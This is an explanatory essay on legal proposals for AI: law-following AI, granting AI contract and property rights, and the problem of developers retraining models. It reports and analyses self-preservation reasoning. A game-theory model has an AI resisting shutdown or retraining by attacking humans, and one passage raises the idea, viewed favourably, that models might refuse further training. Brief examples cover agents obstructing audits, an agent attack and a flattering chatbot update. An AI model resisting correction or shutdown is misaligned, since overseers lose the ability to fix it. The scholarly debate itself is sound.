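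A developer's limits are a fragile protection because the developer can drop them and the government can switch to another supplier. On the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, a new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect without the company's earlier general promise to pause dangerous work. Hegseth also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A statute prohibiting the two uses would apply whichever company supplied the model, and neither the supplier nor the Pentagon could waive it. The Pentagon could then have its "all lawful uses" clause, and it would have less reason to fear a hidden refusal because Anthropic would no longer need its own limits on those uses. Secret violations would still be hard to detect, and Congress may never pass such a law, which would leave people who want these limits relying on the developer.

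## Proposals to bind the AI system itself

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons protect the public only while Anthropic keeps them and the Pentagon uses its models. Some legal scholars would instead place legal duties on the AI itself, so that it would refuse unlawful orders no matter which company supplied it. Others would let AI systems make contracts and own property, which would give them something to lose by breaking a promise. Both proposals are difficult to carry out because a developer can retrain the system that owes the duty.

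### Why an AI might need duties of its own

Human employees are a check on their employers. Under American agency law, they have to obey only lawful instructions, and an employee who commits a wrong on the boss's orders is personally liable for it. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that agency law developed on the assumption that every agent has legal duties of its own. An employer who replaces staff with AI agents gets the work done without anyone who is legally obliged to refuse unlawful instructions.

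The danger is greatest in government. Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders and civil servants may refuse them, so an official who wants to jail opponents illegally needs many people to cooperate. AI agents that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle. Lawsuits afterwards would be a weak substitute for these refusals, because immunity rules often protect the state and its officials.

Private companies could escape control in a different way. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a company entirely with AI agents, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them unsupervised. A court might struggle to hold the founder vicariously liable for conduct by the agents that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. The best argument for placing duties on the AI itself is that they apply when it decides what to do. Liability gives a developer or founder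 a reason to prevent harm, but an agent that refuses to commit the wrong prevents it directly. The agent also doesn't need to work out what the wrong would cost its principal, a roundabout calculation that Cullen O'Keefe's earlier post criticized in vicarious liability.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors". The law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without making it a legal person or giving it rights. The reverse already exists, since a comatose patient has rights but can't be expected to perform duties. The only historical example the authors give of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also concede that once AI agents matter economically, people may be tempted to grant them rights too.

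One objection is that a machine cannot break laws that depend on intention. The article replies that an intention may be largely a plan or disposition to pursue an end and avoid whatever would prevent it. If an agent deleted incriminating files whenever an audit approached, a court could find that it intended to obstruct the audit without deciding whether it was conscious.

Developers would produce law-following agents mainly through training. They already reward models for some responses over others, and OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws. Current models can read statutes and court rulings in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. An agent could also consult a lawyer in a hard case.

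The law would then need to make people build and use such agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest rules for four groups.

| Who | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Developers | Take reasonable care that the agent follows the law |
| Anyone who possesses an agent | Do not knowingly keep one that does not follow the law, with some exceptions |
| Deployers | Strict liability if the agent does not follow the law |
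| Users | Liability for knowingly using an agent that does not follow the law |

For government work that threatens life or liberty, they would also require agents to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before deployment. They are undecided about private companies, because requiring official approval could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. A lighter rule would make developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

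Every rule in the table applies to a person or a company. The AI's duty sets the standard, but an AI without rights has no money to pay a fine, so the rules put pressure on people and companies to make sure the AI meets the standard.

Training may also fail to make AI systems follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that trained models are not code in the conventional sense and that nobody can reduce their behavior to fixed rules. Even systems that obey existing law may cause harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging when AI systems take them at much greater speed or scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules designed to stop human traders from manipulating markets. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the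 Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize their ideas without trying to reach a consensus.

Requiring AI systems to follow the law would do little to make them keep most promises, because the proposal concentrates on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and breaking a promise is usually neither a crime nor a tort. A law-following agent should refuse to defraud a hospital, but it would have no duty of its own to keep summarizing the hospital's records through 2028. It would need the power to make a contract to have that duty, and the Hangzhou court held that an AI lacks this power.

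### Contracts and property for AI

To protect humans, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that some AI systems be given that power, along with the rights to own property and to sue people who harm them. The proposal covers AI with roughly human abilities that can plan strategically and has goals people don't share. Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control, but would run a serious risk if it tried. Salib and Goldstein consider current models too weak to qualify, though the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some reason to doubt that judgment.

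Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. An owner gains nothing from the time an AI spends on its own goals, so the owner has good reason to delete or retrain the system. An AI that foresees this has good reason to resist. They use illustrative numbers to model the situation as a game between AI and humanity, in which an "attack" by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

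| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and end up with 2,000 between them, instead of the 6,000 they would have had if neither attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

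Legal duties alone don't deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete or retrain it, because a penalty would leave it no worse off. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on training rather than deterrence, but their approach depends on successful training, and Salib and Goldstein are concerned with systems whose training has partly failed.

A right not to be deleted works only in some versions of the game. Suppose humans could still exploit the AI, but the law guaranteed an obedient AI 1,500 and left humans 3,500. The AI would do better by obeying than by fighting (1,500 against 1,000), and humans would do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000). But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, which would leave humans less than 2,999,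 so no division would satisfy both sides. Humans also give something up every time they respect the right, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A single contract not to fight would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In the model, a party that takes the goods without giving anything in return gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so without courts nobody trades and each side gets 1. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, cheating yields only 2, while an honest trade gives each side 3.

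Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but trades can be repeated, while a war happens once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. The other rights support the contracts. Without property rights, the owner could take whatever the AI earned, and without the right to sue, people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms.

These rights would also make penalties possible, since an AI with assets would have something to lose.

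Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace would not be certain even then. Contracts make trading the best response to a partner who trades, but attacking remains the best response to an attack. They would therefore grant the rights before AI becomes dangerous, as a sacrifice that signals humans' intent to cooperate.

People must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She saves $200 by paying a slower accountant $300 to do it. An AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better. If it is short of energy, which people need to survive, it would have reason to take the energy and let them starve.

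The figure of 1,667 trades conceals a more awkward assumption. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later gains, and remark that including it would generally just require more trades. But suppose that after each trade there is a constant probability *d* that the relationship ends. The expected total for each side is then

3 / *d*,

which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. If *d* is 0.1%, the expected total is 3,000, and no amount of patience will raise it. Bigger gains from each trade would help. But an AI that expects its developer to replace its goals soon has little reason to value the trades that would come afterwards, so the argument for peace through contracts needs some protection against retraining.

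### Promises a developer cannot make for its model

A developer's own commitments cannot cover every case, and the clearest exception is a deal between the developer and its AI. For example, a developer that suspects a model of concealing its real goals might offer it computing time for projects of its choice if it reveals those goals honestly. The developer cannot promise honesty on the model's behalf, because it would be making the promise to itself and could release itself at any time.

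The developer's offer is genuine, but the model cannot enforce it. Salib and Goldstein note that under current law, an owner may go back on any deal with its AI. An independent trustee could help by holding money for the model's projects and paying it out if the model kept its side of the deal. This would require no new rights for AI. However, the model would have to believe that the trustee existed, and the developer controls most of what the model sees.

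Salib suggests a much larger bargain in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview on an AI safety research podcast. The first human-level AI might agree not to improve itself rapidly, and people might agree not to keep building stronger systems that would compete with it. No single developer could guarantee the human side of that deal, because its competitors could keep building stronger systems.

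Models with published weights are another exception. Anyone can download such a model, retrain it and run it privately. The developer can warrant what it published but can't promise how altered copies will behave. The original model couldn't promise this either, since retraining may remove whatever made it keep its promises. The possession rule that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest at least applies to the right person, whoever holds the weights, but officials would find it hard to enforce on private computers. O'Keefe and colleagues also caution that strict limits on possession could create risks of their own.

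Published weights have an advantage over a snapshot for a hospital that runs its own copy, because no developer can alter or retire that copy. The hospital can keep it through 2028 without a promise from anyone, but its patients then have to trust the hospital, which can retrain the model as easily as a developer could.

Some promises also need to last longer than the company that makes them. A developer might promise to preserve a model for fifty years and go bankrupt after ten. An AI with its own money could keep paying for its servers. If they cost $50,000 a year, a fund of $500,000 would last ten years without interest. But if the company still owned the weights when it failed, its creditors could sell them to a buyer who had made no such promise. To prevent this, the AI or a trustee would have to own the weights before the company failed.

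### Retraining the promisor

Suppose the law allowed an AI to own $1 million and to contract with a hospital to summarize its records for two years. After six months, the developer wants the AI for other work and retrains it to neglect the hospital. The hospital could sue and collect from the AI's account, which it can't do with any model today.

A developer could defeat this protection by training the AI to give its money away before the hospital sued, and the gift would look voluntary. The AI might have a right to sue over unwanted retraining, but the retrained AI might no longer want to, so the hospital or a public official would need the power to bring that claim instead. Law-following AI has the same weakness. If a developer trained away an agent's disposition to refuse unlawful orders, the agent's duty would still exist, but only the rules for developers and other people would give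 it any effect.

An AI's duty or property protects the promisee only if something stops the developer from interfering. Salib and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, discussed whether rights for AI would require training to stop once a model became capable enough to hold them, a question Salib had not thought much about. They considered leaving the original model at work and training a copy, so that five rounds of training would produce five AI systems at different levels of ability. A hospital that had hired the original AI, for example, would keep it. The older systems might still object because the newer ones would compete with them for work. If models could refuse further training altogether, developers might be unable to make them more capable that way, which Salib thought might be good.

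A complete ban on retraining would be dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users, and withdrew it within days. If the model had had a right to keep its goals, that right might have blocked the repair. A better rule would allow urgent repairs, require independent approval for other changes, and keep the AI's money available to compensate anyone whose contract with it was broken by a change.

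Every AI promise therefore depends on restraining the developer and anyone else who can change the model. A statute would be a stronger restraint than the developer's own promise, because the developer could not repeal it. An independent custodian could also hold the weights. Human promises depend on similar restraints. For example, the law forbids an employer to drug or imprison a worker to stop her from keeping her word to someone else. But outsiders are much less likely to notice interference with a model than with a person.

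If a hospital only wants its model snapshot to stay unchanged, a promise from the model adds almost nothing to one from the developer. The model's promise matters more when the model does business with its own money, or when the developer is the other party to the deal.

### Interests, shields and copies

A fine deters only someone who wants to keep the money, and it isn't settled what an AI wants or whether anything can be good or bad for it. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law can rely on behavior, because penalties can influence an AI that responds to incentives whether or not it is conscious. They admit that it remains unclear what some rights would mean for an AI, such as a right to compensation for emotional distress if it has no emotions.

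Their reply works only while the AI's goals stay reasonably stable. A developer could train an AI to be indifferent to money, and fines would then no longer deter it. The hospital could still collect compensation, so property is useful to whoever receives a promise even when it doesn't influence the AI that made the promise.

Critics also fear that companies will use an AI's legal duties to escape their own. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an AI's duties would add to those of developers and users, who would still have to ensure that the AI follows the law. That is a good answer for law-following AI, but the danger is greater if AI can own property, because a company could release a risky system that owns only $10,000 and tell victims to sue the system.

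Salib would place much of the liability on the AI, because he assumes the company no longer controls it after release, but would keep the company liable for careless training. But a company that can still retrain its AI has not given up control, and the law should hold it liable for whatever the AI cannot pay. Salib points out that the law need not let an AI escape its debts through bankruptcy. An AI that owed $2 million, had $200,000 and earned $300,000 a year could pay the rest in six years, unless it lost its customers to newer models first. Filan suggested that an AI might have to buy insurance from its developer, which would give the developer a reason to make it safe. Salib worried that the developer, as the only seller, could charge far too much.

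It is also unclear which AI would owe the money when many copies of a model run at once. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible to treat copies as a single actor if they have identical goals and can coordinate, but a court would need a more definite rule. In the interview, Salib treats this as a practical choice rather than a search for an AI's true boundary, and notes that the law once gave the father ownership of all of a household's property. The law might assign legal identity to a registered account rather than to a set of weights.

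An account shared by many copies would need a limit on the total they could promise. If a thousand copies shared $1 million and each promised a different customer up to $10,000 in compensation, their promises could total $10 million. The register would have to stop accepting promises after the hundredth, or customers would have to accept that the money might run out.

A company's debts stay with it when its directors and staff change. O'Keefe and colleagues note that directors who deliberately make a company break the law violate their own duties, and that courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break it. If a company neglects the required formalities, a court may hold its owners liable. Lawmakers could treat AI systems like companies, letting developers retrain a system while it keeps its account and debts.

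The comparison with a company is weaker for promises about behavior. When a company's staff change, its directors can tell the new staff to finish the work the old staff promised. After a developer retrains an AI, the only party able to give that instruction may be the developer, which wanted the change. Such an AI is more like a subsidiary whose parent appoints every director than an independent company. Businesses that deal with such subsidiaries often ask the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's obligations, and a hospital that signs a contract with an AI should ask the developer to guarantee the AI's obligations.
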